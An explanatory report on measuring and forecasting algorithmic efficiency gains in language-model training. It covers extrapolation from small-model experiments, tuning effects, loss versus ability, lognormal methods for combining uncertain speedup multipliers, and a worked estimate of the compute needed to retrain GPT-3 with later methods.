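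In Karpathy's nanochat experiments, an agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model over two days and kept about 20. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), applying them to a 24-layer model cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup. Fortune (2026) describes the larger model as still fairly small. The changes therefore helped at a second size, but neither account gives the speedup at 12 layers, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the gain transferred. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a larger speedup of 1.3x on the nanochat task, measured at a small compute budget.

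### From 31 to a forecast for a frontier developer

A frontier developer would gain far less than 31-fold by adopting the speedrun's recipe, even if every improvement worked at scale, because it already uses much of that recipe. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas and found that techniques contestants took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and inventions for 1.6.

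A developer that already had the imported techniques could gain at most a 4.8× speedup (3.0 × 1.6) from the rest. If it also had equivalents of the adaptations, the remaining speedup would be 1.6×, part of which comes from Muon, which several developers now use. This division is approximate because the speedups are measured in time and METR relied partly on an AI model's judgement to classify the records. Still, the relevant starting point for extrapolation is a multiplier between 1 and about 5, before any reduction for tricks that work only in small models.

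Better methods could save more than that range at the frontier. The contest holds the training text fixed, so it excludes gains from better data. It also keeps the model near 124 million active parameters and ends the run after about 80 seconds, so contestants are unlikely to find methods whose advantage appears only in much larger runs, such as Chinchilla's split of compute.

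## Estimating the trend from small runs

Contestants in the speedrun test most ideas at one model size, but measuring a trend requires comparisons at several. Small models make this practical because the compute for a run grows with roughly the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million.

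### Designing the test

The experimenter trains both methods at three or more sizes, spread as widely as the budget allows. At every size, the experimenter tunes each method's hyperparameters separately, with the same number of attempts. The experimenter compares only finished runs, after the learning rate has come down, and calculates the multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. At the largest size, this requires an extra run of the old method, with twice the compute if the multiplier is 2. Without that run, the multiplier at the largest size is an extrapolation, as it was in the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers.

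The trend s is the slope of the multiplier against compute, with both on logarithmic scales. It is best to leave the largest size out of the first fit and see whether the line predicts it. Suppose the multiplier is 1.3 for a model of 4 million parameters and 1.7 for one of 34 million. With 32 tokens per parameter, these runs take about 3.4×10^15 and 2.2×10^17 FLOP, a 64-fold difference, so

s = ln(1.7/1.3) / ln(64) = 0.065

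Training a model of 134 million parameters takes another 16 times as much compute, so the predicted multiplier is 1.7 × 16^0.065, or 2.0. A measured multiplier of 0.9 would show that the trend is wrong. A measurement of 1.7 would suggest that the gain had stopped growing, but it would be weak evidence. If each of the three multipliers has an error of 10%, the difference between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of about 20%, more than the gap between 1.7 and 2.0. Testing the trend at a held-out size can therefore detect large errors, but detecting smaller ones requires a size far above the fitted sizes.

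### How much tuning small models need

Earlier surveys had found that scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues suspected that poor tuning was the cause. They trained Transformers of seven sizes, fitted scaling laws to the models with 4 to 34 million parameters, refined their procedure on the 67- and 134-million-parameter models, and kept the 268-million-parameter model for a final test. That model's full run took about 1.4×10^19 FLOP, about 70 million times less compute than frontier scale in 2026.

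At each size they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best results. They tried about 3,800 configurations in all. With only 4 configurations per size, the best losses followed no visible law. With 16, they were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but predicted the larger models' losses poorly, and with 256 it predicted them accurately.

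Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of training text halved the squared error on the test model, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut it by 98%. However, the law was recognizable without either refinement.

The final law typically missed the test model's loss by 0.0045 bits per character. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.012 nats per token, equivalent to a 13% difference in compute if the excess loss is 1 and the exponent is 0.095. This is a very accurate prediction of loss, but an error of this size could hide a multiplier of 1.1.

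Good hyperparameter settings become more common as models grow. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent ways that changing the settings affects the loss near its minimum, also fell towards one. This number largely determines how many runs a search needs. Under Lourie and colleagues' formula, a search that takes 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters would take about 14 with one and almost 860 with three.

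They conclude that experimenters should search settings thoroughly in small models and then adjust them only a little in large ones. This is sensible for building a good model but risky for measuring a small gain. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 in loss per token, over ten times the difference that separated a multiplier of 1.1 from one of 1.4 in the Muon studies. The pattern might also differ under μP, which they did not test.

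If small models are harder to tune, trying too few hyperparameter settings can create a false trend. Suppose the true multiplier is constant and both methods get 16 tuning attempts at each model size. If the old method is more sensitive to its hyperparameters, it falls furthest short of its well-tuned performance in the smallest models, so the measured multiplier starts too high and appears to shrink with scale. If the new method is more sensitive, the multiplier starts too low and appears to grow.

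Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a tuning budget between sizes. Their example has four sizes, each using four times as much compute per run as the one below, and the target is one step above the largest. An error at the largest size carries over to the prediction in full, an error at the smallest or second-largest is halved, and an error at the second-smallest has no effect. The largest size should therefore get about 20% fewer runs than the second-largest, but three times as much compute. They have not yet tested this plan experimentally.

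### Why the direction is more reliable than the amount

Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to whether a Transformer should normalize its signals before each layer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. The original Transformer used post-norm. Other researchers switched to pre-norm in 2018, a study the next year found post-norm better for some translation tasks, and a theoretical analysis in 2020 resolved the question in favour of pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues compared the two at 4 and 34 million parameters and held out the results at 134 million. They ran about 510 post-norm configurations at each of the smaller sizes and 128 at the largest, and 128 pre-norm configurations at every size. The whole experiment used about as much compute as five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

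They checked four assumptions before comparing the architectures: that the best results of each random search have the statistical pattern expected near an optimum, that larger models are easier to tune, that models with equal loss get similar scores on simple tests, and that the fitted law predicts the held-out size. Pre-norm did well on all four. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout, and its law predicted the held-out model less well.

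Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range. Whether it stays ahead at larger scales depends on whether the two architectures share an irreducible loss. Fits with shared and separate values predicted the held-out model's loss about equally well, so the question remains open. Lourie and colleagues therefore base their preference for pre-norm mainly on the losses near the tested range and on how hard post-norm is to tune. They already knew the accepted answer, so the case shows that small runs can recover a known answer. Choosing correctly between two designs when nobody knows the answer is harder.

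The direction of a trend is easier to establish than the size of the gain, as the earlier numerical example shows. If the held-out multiplier does turn out to be 2.0, a line fitted to all three points has a slope of 0.062 with a standard error of 0.020. The slope is about three standard errors above zero, so the gain is very probably growing over this range. Extended to 10^27 FLOP, the line gives a multiplier of 6.8, with a one-standard-deviation range of 4.3 to 10.7. Bending curves or unequal irreducible losses would widen that range further and could even reverse the direction.

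### From loss to useful ability

A multiplier measured by loss applies to ability only if models with the same loss are equally capable. This is roughly true when they have trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), plotting each one's loss on general text against its loss on correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same text fell close to a single curve, even when some were Transformers and others used the very different Mamba architecture. Model size and learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

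Changing the training text shifted the curve relating loss on general text to loss on test questions. Two Transformers of 417 million parameters, one trained on educational web pages and the other on a general web collection called C4, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five sets of general text, but their average losses on test questions were 4.04 and 4.78. Replacing the Transformers with Mamba models of about the same size changed the test-question losses by only 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. Even a change of 0.16 would matter when distinguishing an efficiency multiplier of 1.1 from one of 1.4, so the rule works better for large gains than for small ones.

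Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found a pattern that may explain this. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with six different optimizers on the same text and compared their losses on many batches of held-out text. After the first 2,000 training steps, switching optimizers shifted the loss by nearly the same amount on every batch. Moderate changes to the architecture had a similar effect, but training on text from a different source could change which batches were easy or hard. If a better optimizer lowers the loss evenly, two models with the same average loss should also have the same loss on each kind of text. The models could still differ in a skill that affects only a few tokens without the difference showing up in such averages.

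There are exceptions even when the training text is the same. *Nexus* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 2.3 billion parameters, a modified optimizer improved results on other tasks while leaving the training loss almost unchanged. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. In three of five groups, some models with lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), loss is a poor guide to skills such as finding a fact in the text the model is reading. Even its 8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on reasoning, so experiments at ordinary research scale may be unable to compare architectures on reasoning.

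Even if models with equal loss have equal ability, that ability can be hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The text used to measure loss could also change which training dataset looked better. On a set of conversational questions, one dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on code. Some of the irregularity may come from the experiments themselves, since one task had an erratic trend in one group's results and a smooth one in another's.

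The 39% figure therefore doesn't undermine a multiplier for a new optimizer or architecture. If the method reaches every loss with a third of the compute, and equal loss means equal ability, it also reaches every ability with a third of the compute, including those whose arrival nobody can predict. The argument fails for improvements to the training text, where a forecaster needs results on the tasks themselves.

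Loss is also misleading if the test text resembles the training text, because a change that helps a model memorize will then look like a gain in efficiency. In a discussion recorded in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said that the company's private code is still its best test text because it is known not to be public.

### Can small experiments find large gains?

Josephson and Davidson disagree about whether major advances need large experiments. The answer depends partly on how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett (2025) estimated this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

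| Innovation | Year | FLOP for the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8×10^19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10^19 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | 5.6×10^20 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6×10^19 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1×10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2×10^23 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, which can be confirmed without a long training run. Barnett found that about half would have been possible with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

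These figures support the view that researchers can discover large gains with little compute. The first Transformers and early mixture-of-experts models were tiny by today's standards. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's results from runs with no more than a thousandth of its compute, so careful extrapolation can work. But comparing two methods is harder than predicting one model's results, because it requires much smaller errors in the predicted loss.

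On the other hand, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason, or training it on human feedback, would probably have seemed a waste of time. OpenAI's staff also said they did several very large trial runs for GPT-4.5, so they evidently did not consider small experiments sufficient.

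The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose 100 ideas look good in small models and 10 of them also work in large ones. Every success then began in a small experiment, but a new idea with a good small-scale result has only a 10% chance of working in large models. We can't calculate that percentage from the history of successful ideas, because it leaves out the 90 that failed. Famous advances are also unusually easy to detect. The Transformer already had a severalfold advantage over the LSTM in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, whereas tuning errors can hide a gain of 10%.

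Barnett acknowledges that his data have the same gap. His totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished work from closed laboratories, and many later studies that confirmed an idea at larger scale. They are better evidence about the resources needed to propose an innovation than about those needed to know that it will work at the frontier.

The compute needed to develop an algorithmic innovation is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). That is much faster than chips became cheaper, but slower than the fivefold annual growth of frontier training runs. If both trends continue, the ratio of frontier training compute to the compute used in the original experiments will roughly double every year, and forecasters will have to extrapolate further even as the experiments get bigger.

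### What to look for in a paper

- Three or more model sizes, spanning at least a hundredfold range of compute.
- Equally thorough tuning of both methods at each size, or a tested rule such as μP for adjusting the settings. For models of a few million parameters, a dozen configurations is too few.
- Finished runs only, with repeats under different random seeds if the claimed gain is below about 10%.
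- A run of the old method that matches the new method's loss at the largest size.
- A held-out size well above the fitted ones, with the error of the prediction.
- Fits with both shared and separate irreducible losses. If they disagree about the winner, only the comparison near the data is usable.
- The same training text for both methods, and test text that neither has seen. If the training text differs, look for results on tasks.
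- The number of ideas the researchers tried before they found this one.

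## Lognormal distributions: stating and combining uncertain multipliers

The three-size example in the last section ended with a multiplier of 6.8 at 10^27 FLOP and a one-standard-deviation range of 4.3 to 10.7. The two ends of the range are equally far from 6.8 as ratios, though not as differences, since 6.8 is about 1.6 times 4.3 and 10.7 is about 1.6 times 6.8. If the error in the logarithm of a multiplier follows a normal distribution, the multiplier follows a lognormal distribution.

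A lognormal distribution suits an uncertain multiplier partly because it gives no probability to negative values, which a multiplier can't take. Doubling and halving are also steps of equal size on a logarithmic scale, +0.69 and −0.69 in natural logarithms, so a method that halves the compute needed cancels one that doubles it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multipliers can be combined by addition.

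### From an 80% interval to a distribution

An 80% interval from a to b leaves a 10% chance on each side. In a normal distribution those two points are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so

μ = (ln a + ln b)/2

σ = ln(b/a)/2.563

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. The median multiplier is e^μ, which equals √(ab).

A forecaster might start from a speedup of 6 measured in small models and give an 80% interval of 1.25 to 6 for a much larger one. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a μ of 1.007, a median of 2.74 and a σ of about 0.61. A normal distribution with the same interval would be centred on 3.6 and would give a 2.5% chance to negative multipliers, which are meaningless.

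The divisor is 3.290 for a 90% interval and 3.920 for a 95% one. The online calculator Guesstimate treats the ends of a lognormal range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, according to its *input types* documentation. A forecaster who entered an 80% interval of 1.25 to 6 would get the right median but too small a σ, 0.48, and the calculated chance of a multiplier below 1 would be 1.7% instead of 5%.

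Some published intervals come with a central estimate. According to Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide to modelling uncertain inputs, if an interval from a to b came from a lognormal distribution and the estimate is the distribution's median, the estimate should equal √(ab) apart from rounding. Muon's multiplier of 1.55, with its interval of 1.49 to 1.63, passes this check, since √(1.49 × 1.63) is about 1.56.

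### Median or mean?

The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median:

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

For the interval of 1.25 to 6, the mean is about 3.3, and the median is 2.74. The two ends are equally far from the median as ratios, but 6 is 3.3 above it and 1.25 is only 1.5 below it, so high values raise the mean more than low values lower it. The true multiplier has a 62% chance of being below the mean.

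The gap widens quickly as σ grows, and once b is more than about 700 times a, the mean is higher than b. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used lognormal distributions set from 80% intervals to predict when AI will outperform the best programmers at a leading AI company. One input is the length of task such a system must be able to handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland's interval runs from 1 month to 1,200 years, which gives a median of 10 years and a mean of about 10,700 years.

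The median, reported with the interval, is usually a better summary than the mean. It also stays consistent when the ratio is inverted. If the median multiplier is 2.74, the median share of the old compute that the new method needs is 1/2.74, or 37%. The mean share is 44%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.3, whereas the mean multiplier is 3.3. A developer who must reach a fixed level of performance should use the 44% to estimate average compute use, while one with a fixed budget should use the 3.3 to estimate average effective compute. A forecaster who reports a mean therefore has to state which quantity was averaged.

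### Combining several multipliers

When the multipliers are jointly lognormal, their product is lognormal too. Its μ is the sum of the separate values of μ, so the medians multiply. Its variance on the log scale is

σ²(total) = Σσᵢ² + 2·Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the second sum covers every pair of methods and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their log multipliers. If the uncertainties are independent, the second sum is zero.

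Suppose a forecaster combines five methods, each with a median multiplier of 2.5 and a σ of 0.6, which gives an 80% interval of about 1.2 to 5.4. The median of the product is 2.5^5, or about 98, regardless of how the multipliers are correlated.

| Correlation between every pair | σ of the product | 80% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 17 to 550 | 240 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 10 to 980 | 490 |
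| 0.5 | 2.32 | 5 to 1,900 | 1,450 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2 to 4,600 | 8,800 |

The chance that the combined gain exceeds 1,000 is 4% in the first row and 16% in the third. A common shortcut is to multiply the five low ends together and the five high ends together. This gives the interval in the last row, so it amounts to assuming perfect correlation.

Some correlation is likely when all the estimates rest on small experiments. If gains in small models generally carry over poorly to large ones, all five multipliers will be lower than expected. Weakly tuned baselines could also have inflated all of them. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly sampled most of their quantities with a positive correlation, because the obstacles they were estimating are probably hard or easy together. MathWorks, which makes statistical software, gives an insurance example in which two kinds of loss depend on the same random conditions,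 and a simulation that ignores this could lead to the wrong conclusion.

A forecaster can choose ρ by imagining that one method's multiplier is known. Suppose it is 4.6, one standard deviation above its median of 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the median for each other method should rise from 2.5 to 3.4. If that revision seems too large, ρ should be lower.

To simulate equal correlations, the forecaster draws one standard normal number Z that all the methods share and another, Zᵢ, for each method:

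ln fᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ·(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ)

Exponentiating gives the multipliers, and their product is one possible total. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of the total. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe a more general tool, the copula, which joins separately judged distributions of any shape with a stated degree of dependence. They use one to join a lognormal distribution to a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1.

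The formulas are enough for a plain product, but models with sums or caps generally need simulation. Setting every parameter in such a model to its median can be misleading. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that this sometimes gives a significantly different answer from the median of the simulations.

### Methods that change each other's gains

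Correlation is part of the forecaster's uncertainty, and it widens the interval without moving the median. Methods can also interact, so that one changes how much another saves. An interaction moves the median, even when the forecaster knows every separate multiplier exactly. For example, the optimizer Adam saves compute on Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains were well below the product of the separate gains. For the change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 at a loss of 5.3, but the measured multiplier was 7.9. For the four refinements that separate the "retro" Transformer from the modern one, the product is 3.55 and the measured multiplier was 1.33.

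These are nearly the same result counted twice, because the four refinements are part of the longer sequence and both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The shortfall also depends on how it is measured. Fitted scaling curves give the figures of 7.9 and 1.33, whereas individual training curves give 5.9 and 2.7. By the second method, the combined gain from the four refinements falls short of the product of their separate gains by a factor of only 1.3.

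The direction of the error depends on how the experimenter measured the separate gains. Consider two methods that together cut the compute for a given loss from 12 units to 4, a true multiplier of 3:

| | Methods that need each other | Methods that fix the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compute with neither | 12 | 12 |
| Compute with either one alone | 8 | 6 |
| Compute with both | 4 | 4 |
| Product of gains when each is added to the old recipe | 2.25 | 4 |
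| Product of gains when each is removed from the new recipe | 4 | 2.25 |

Gundlach and colleagues removed components one at a time from the modern recipe, so their result fits the left-hand column. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts, which would exaggerate how much of a century's progress came from engines. Most published speedups come from adding a method to an existing recipe, which risks the overlap in the right-hand column, and the ablations are weak evidence about how large that overlap is.

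The data and model improvements that Dwarkesh Podcast tested also combined to less than their product. Their separate multipliers were 12.0 and 3.7, which multiply to 44, but the gain measured for both together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Dwarkesh Podcast still describes the two as mostly independent, because adding fixed effects for each training recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible because adding scores corresponds to multiplying compute only if every combination's score rises at the same steady rate with the logarithm of compute, and the test of additivity covered a single compute budget.

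### Conditional estimates in a fixed order

A forecaster can allow for interactions by listing the methods in a fixed order and estimating each multiplier assuming all the earlier methods are already in place. In the left-hand column above, the first method cuts compute from 12 to 8, a multiplier of 1.5, and the next cuts it from 8 to 4, a multiplier of 2. In the right-hand column, the multipliers are 2 and then 1.5. The product is 3 in either order.

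However, the separate figures depend on the order in which the methods are added, because when methods overlap, the first one's figure includes the gain they share. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) makes this point about savings in startup time. Four successive reductions add up to exactly the 13.2 minutes saved only because each is measured from the step before. The exact total is therefore not evidence that the techniques are independent, and two of them act on the same phases of startup.

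Conditional estimates are harder to support with data because few experiments test a method on top of everything else on the forecaster's list. Gundlach and colleagues had a measured total, so they could shrink the logarithm of each separate gain by the same proportion until the product of the gains matched that total. Applying this method to the four refinements alone, whose combined multiplier is 1.33, would cut the multiplier for rotary position encoding from 1.44 to about 1.09.

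They had no such total for the methods they took from other studies. To estimate all progress at small scale, they multiplied the measured 7.9 by 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), which gives about 76. If those gains overlap, the true total is lower, but their argument would still hold because it depends only on the total being well below the historical estimate of 22,000.

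Conditional multipliers can still have correlated errors. The order fixes the medians, and the forecaster has to choose ρ separately.

### Harmful methods and thin tails

A lognormally distributed multiplier is always positive but can be below 1, which means the method wastes compute. With a median of 2.5 and a σ of 0.6, each of the five methods above has a 6% chance of wasting compute. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 28%.

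Some forecasters replace every sampled value below 1 with exactly 1, reasoning that a developer would drop a harmful method. For these five methods, this raises the combined median by less than 10%. The effect is much larger for weak methods. Five independent methods with a median of 1.1 and a σ of 0.6 have a combined median of 1.6. Replacing the values below 1 raises it to nearly 4, because low draws no longer offset the high ones.

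The cut-off is reasonable only if the developer can tell which methods are harmful at full scale. A developer who has tested them only on small models can't drop a method that fails for the first time in the final run. Testing at intermediate sizes would catch some of these failures, so the best treatment is probably somewhere between leaving the samples alone and cutting them all off at 1.

The tails of a lognormal distribution may also be too thin. With the interval of 1.25 to 6, a multiplier of 0.52 or less has only a 0.3% chance, yet 0.52 is the value measured for sparse attention in the smaller of two models. A forecaster who puts the chance of a serious incompatibility at a few percent needs a different distribution.

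Thin tails are a particular problem when the forecaster estimates the error from a few measurements. The earlier example with tests at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP assumed each test's error was known to be 10%, which gave a σ of 0.57 at 10^27 FLOP and an 80% interval extending a factor of 2.1 in either direction. If the forecaster had instead estimated the 10% from how far the three points lay from the fitted line, only one degree of freedom would remain for estimating the error, because fitting a line uses two. The correct distribution for the log multiplier would then be Student's t with one degree of freedom, whose 80% interval extends 3.08 standard errors each way instead of the normal's 1.28. The factor would grow from 2.1 to 5.8, and the multiplier would no longer have a finite mean.

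### A method that transfers or doesn't

The distribution for an uncertain multiplier can have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 60% chance of working at frontier scale. If it works, its multiplier has a median of 3 and a σ of 0.3. If it doesn't, its multiplier has a median of 1 and a σ of 0.1.

The forecast is a mixture of two lognormal distributions. Its mean is the weighted average of the two means:

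0.6 × 3.14 + 0.4 × 1.005 = 2.29

The median has to be calculated from the cumulative probabilities. The "fails" case has a 40% probability, nearly all of it below a multiplier of 2, so the median is the point where the "works" case contributes another 10%. That is one sixth of the "works" case's 60%, which it reaches at a multiplier of 2.24. The same method gives an 80% interval of 0.93 to 4.0.

A single lognormal distribution with that interval would have a median of 1.94, and its most likely values would be ones the forecaster considers unlikely. The single lognormal would put 25% of its probability between 1.3 and 1.9, where the mixture puts only 4%.

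Mixtures also change how gains combine. If the outcomes of two such methods are independent, there is a 36% chance that both work, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. If both depend on the same unknown fact about large models, there is a 60% chance that both work and a 40% chance that neither does.

Lifland and Jurkovic modeled future growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as a mixture. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to faster growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

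### Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that uses lognormal distributions to forecast when AI will transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The model uses Epoch's Direct Approach, which extrapolates a scaling law to estimate the compute required. Each simulation then projects spending, hardware and algorithmic progress to find the first year in which effective compute exceeds that requirement. The median year was 2029, with an 80% interval of 2025 to 2084.

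Three inputs determine algorithmic progress, two of them expressed in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The medians and intervals below follow from the distributions in the model's appendix.

| Input | Distribution | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in computer vision, in orders of magnitude | Normal, mean 0.550, standard deviation 0.156 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Transfer factor from computer vision to transformative AI | Lognormal, μ = −0.410, σ = 0.488 | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 |
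| Largest possible total gain, in orders of magnitude | Lognormal, μ = 1.65, σ = 0.656 | 5.2 | 2.2 to 12 |

Multiplying the first two gives the yearly rate r. After t years the uncapped gain v is 10^(rt), and the model limits it with the formula

gain = l·(1 − e^(−v/l))

where l is the largest possible gain. While v is far below l, the gain is almost equal to v, and as v passes l, it levels off at l.

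The lognormal distributions here apply to the exponent, not the multiplier. The median transfer factor of 0.66 turns a hundredfold gain in computer vision into a gain of 100^0.66, or about 21, rather than 66. Applying the distribution to the exponent also makes the uncertainty much wider. With progress in vision held at 0.55, the median gain after ten years is about 4,500, but the 80% range of the transfer factor gives gains from 90 to 6.6 million before the limit applies. Each simulation draws the factor once and uses it for every year, so the yearly errors are perfectly correlated and accumulate.

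This distribution has no finite mean, because 10^x grows faster than the lognormal probability of x shrinks as x gets large. The largest possible gain is always above 1, since a lognormal exponent is always positive.

The inputs are uncertain enough to matter more than these choices. In its main text, Epoch AI estimates yearly progress in vision at 0.4 orders of magnitude, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, which disagrees with the appendix. The appendix is probably out of date, because its figures match an older interval, 0.35 to 0.75, from an internal poll that Epoch AI replaced in July 2023. Using 0.4 instead of 0.55 lowers the median gain after ten years from about 4,500 to 450.

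Other forecasters expected even slower progress. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compared the model with predictions from a forecasting tournament. Epoch AI's default at the time was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. The tournament's superforecasters, who had strong track records, gave 0.09 to 0.2, and its experts gave 0.15 to 0.23. The tournament's ranges are 90% intervals and Epoch AI's is an 80% interval, so the superforecasters were even more confident than the widths of the ranges suggest. Over ten years, their range implies an 8- to 100-fold gain, while Epoch AI's implies a gain of 130-fold to 3.2 million-fold.

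## A worked forecast: retraining GPT-3 with later methods

The forecaster who discounted the updated Transformer's sixfold speedup used it as the first input to a larger forecast. In a post on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2024, the forecaster asked how much less compute OpenAI would then need to match GPT-3, which it had trained about four years earlier.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3.14×10^23 FLOP, running 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. A model would match GPT-3 if it scored about as well on standard benchmarks and users preferred it about half the time. Nobody had tried to train such a model with as little compute as possible, and the forecaster didn't expect anyone to, because there was no longer a market for it. The forecaster therefore had to estimate by multiplying separate gains.

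Published speedups are often exaggerated, so the forecaster considered only a few well-known methods with large reported effects. The forecaster took them in a fixed order and estimated each gain with the earlier methods already in place. The forecaster also assumed that the new model could not learn from any model as strong as GPT-3, and did so because they wanted the estimate to apply to frontier developers, who have no stronger model to learn from.

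### The six inputs

| Factor | Reported gain | Interval entered | Median listed | Median implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Transformer recipe | 6 | 1.25 to 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 4 to 7 | 1.25 to 5 (90%) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Unpublished methods | none | 1.5 to 13 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Chinchilla allocation | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 (normal) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Data quality | 3 to 3.5 | 1 to 6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
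| Hardware use | about 2 to 3.7 | 1.7 to 3.3 (normal) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Unless marked otherwise, intervals are 80% and distributions are lognormal. The forecaster found it a little suspicious that the listed medians were so similar.

The main reason to apply a penalty to the recipe was that the tested models were small. The forecaster also compared two large models, Meta's Llama-65B and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had nearly the same compute budget and design. Only Llama used rotary position encoding, but their benchmark scores were about equal. This is weak evidence, since the two models trained on different text and the comparison covers only one part of the recipe.

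Published comparisons of mixture-of-experts models with dense ones showed gains of 4x to 7x. The forecaster cut this to a median of 2.5x because a paper from Meta had found that the advantage shrank with scale. But Meta had used 512 experts, far more than the 8 or 16 thought to be in OpenAI's and Mistral's models.

The figure for unpublished methods is based on indirect evidence. Google's Gemini Ultra had reportedly used four to five times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing better on language tasks. OpenAI had also cut its prices by a factor of 2.5 with GPT-4 Turbo while improving the model, and had hired many researchers from Google. The forecaster guessed that OpenAI's methods were at least twice as efficient as Google's, then allowed for methods Google had kept secret.

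Estimating the gain from Chinchilla's split of compute between parameters and text took less guesswork. The company MosaicML estimated that a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens would slightly outperform GPT-3 using 1.1×10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The forecaster centred the distribution on this figure but made the interval wide because Chinchilla's rule might work differently for mixture-of-experts models.

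The forecaster based the data quality estimate on two results from small models. Microsoft's phi-1.5-web-only beat a Falcon model of similar size with about 3.5 times fewer tokens, and the Falcon team's filtered web text seemed to be worth a factor of 3 over the Pile, an older public collection. Microsoft had used GPT-4 to label 100,000 examples for its filter. The forecaster allowed this despite the rule against stronger models, because people could have done the labelling for about €25,000, at one example a minute and €15 an hour. The forecaster applied the penalty because both tests were small and the phi and Falcon architectures differ.

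Better hardware use reduces the chip time needed for training, but not the number of FLOP. GPT-3's chips ran at 19.6% of their theoretical speed. Google later reached 46.2% with PaLM, and a developer of faster attention code reported 72% on small models. The chosen interval corresponds to 33% to 65% of theoretical speed.

### The result, and a recalculation

The forecaster drew repeatedly from the six distributions, replaced any draw below 1 with 1, and multiplied the six values together each time. The median saving was 170-fold in compute and 414-fold in hardware, which also counts better hardware use. There was a 27% chance that the hardware saving exceeded 1,000-fold. At the median, 1,264 H100 chips, which together match the original cluster's peak speed, would finish training in about 51 minutes. The median compute saving is equivalent to 3.6-fold a year.

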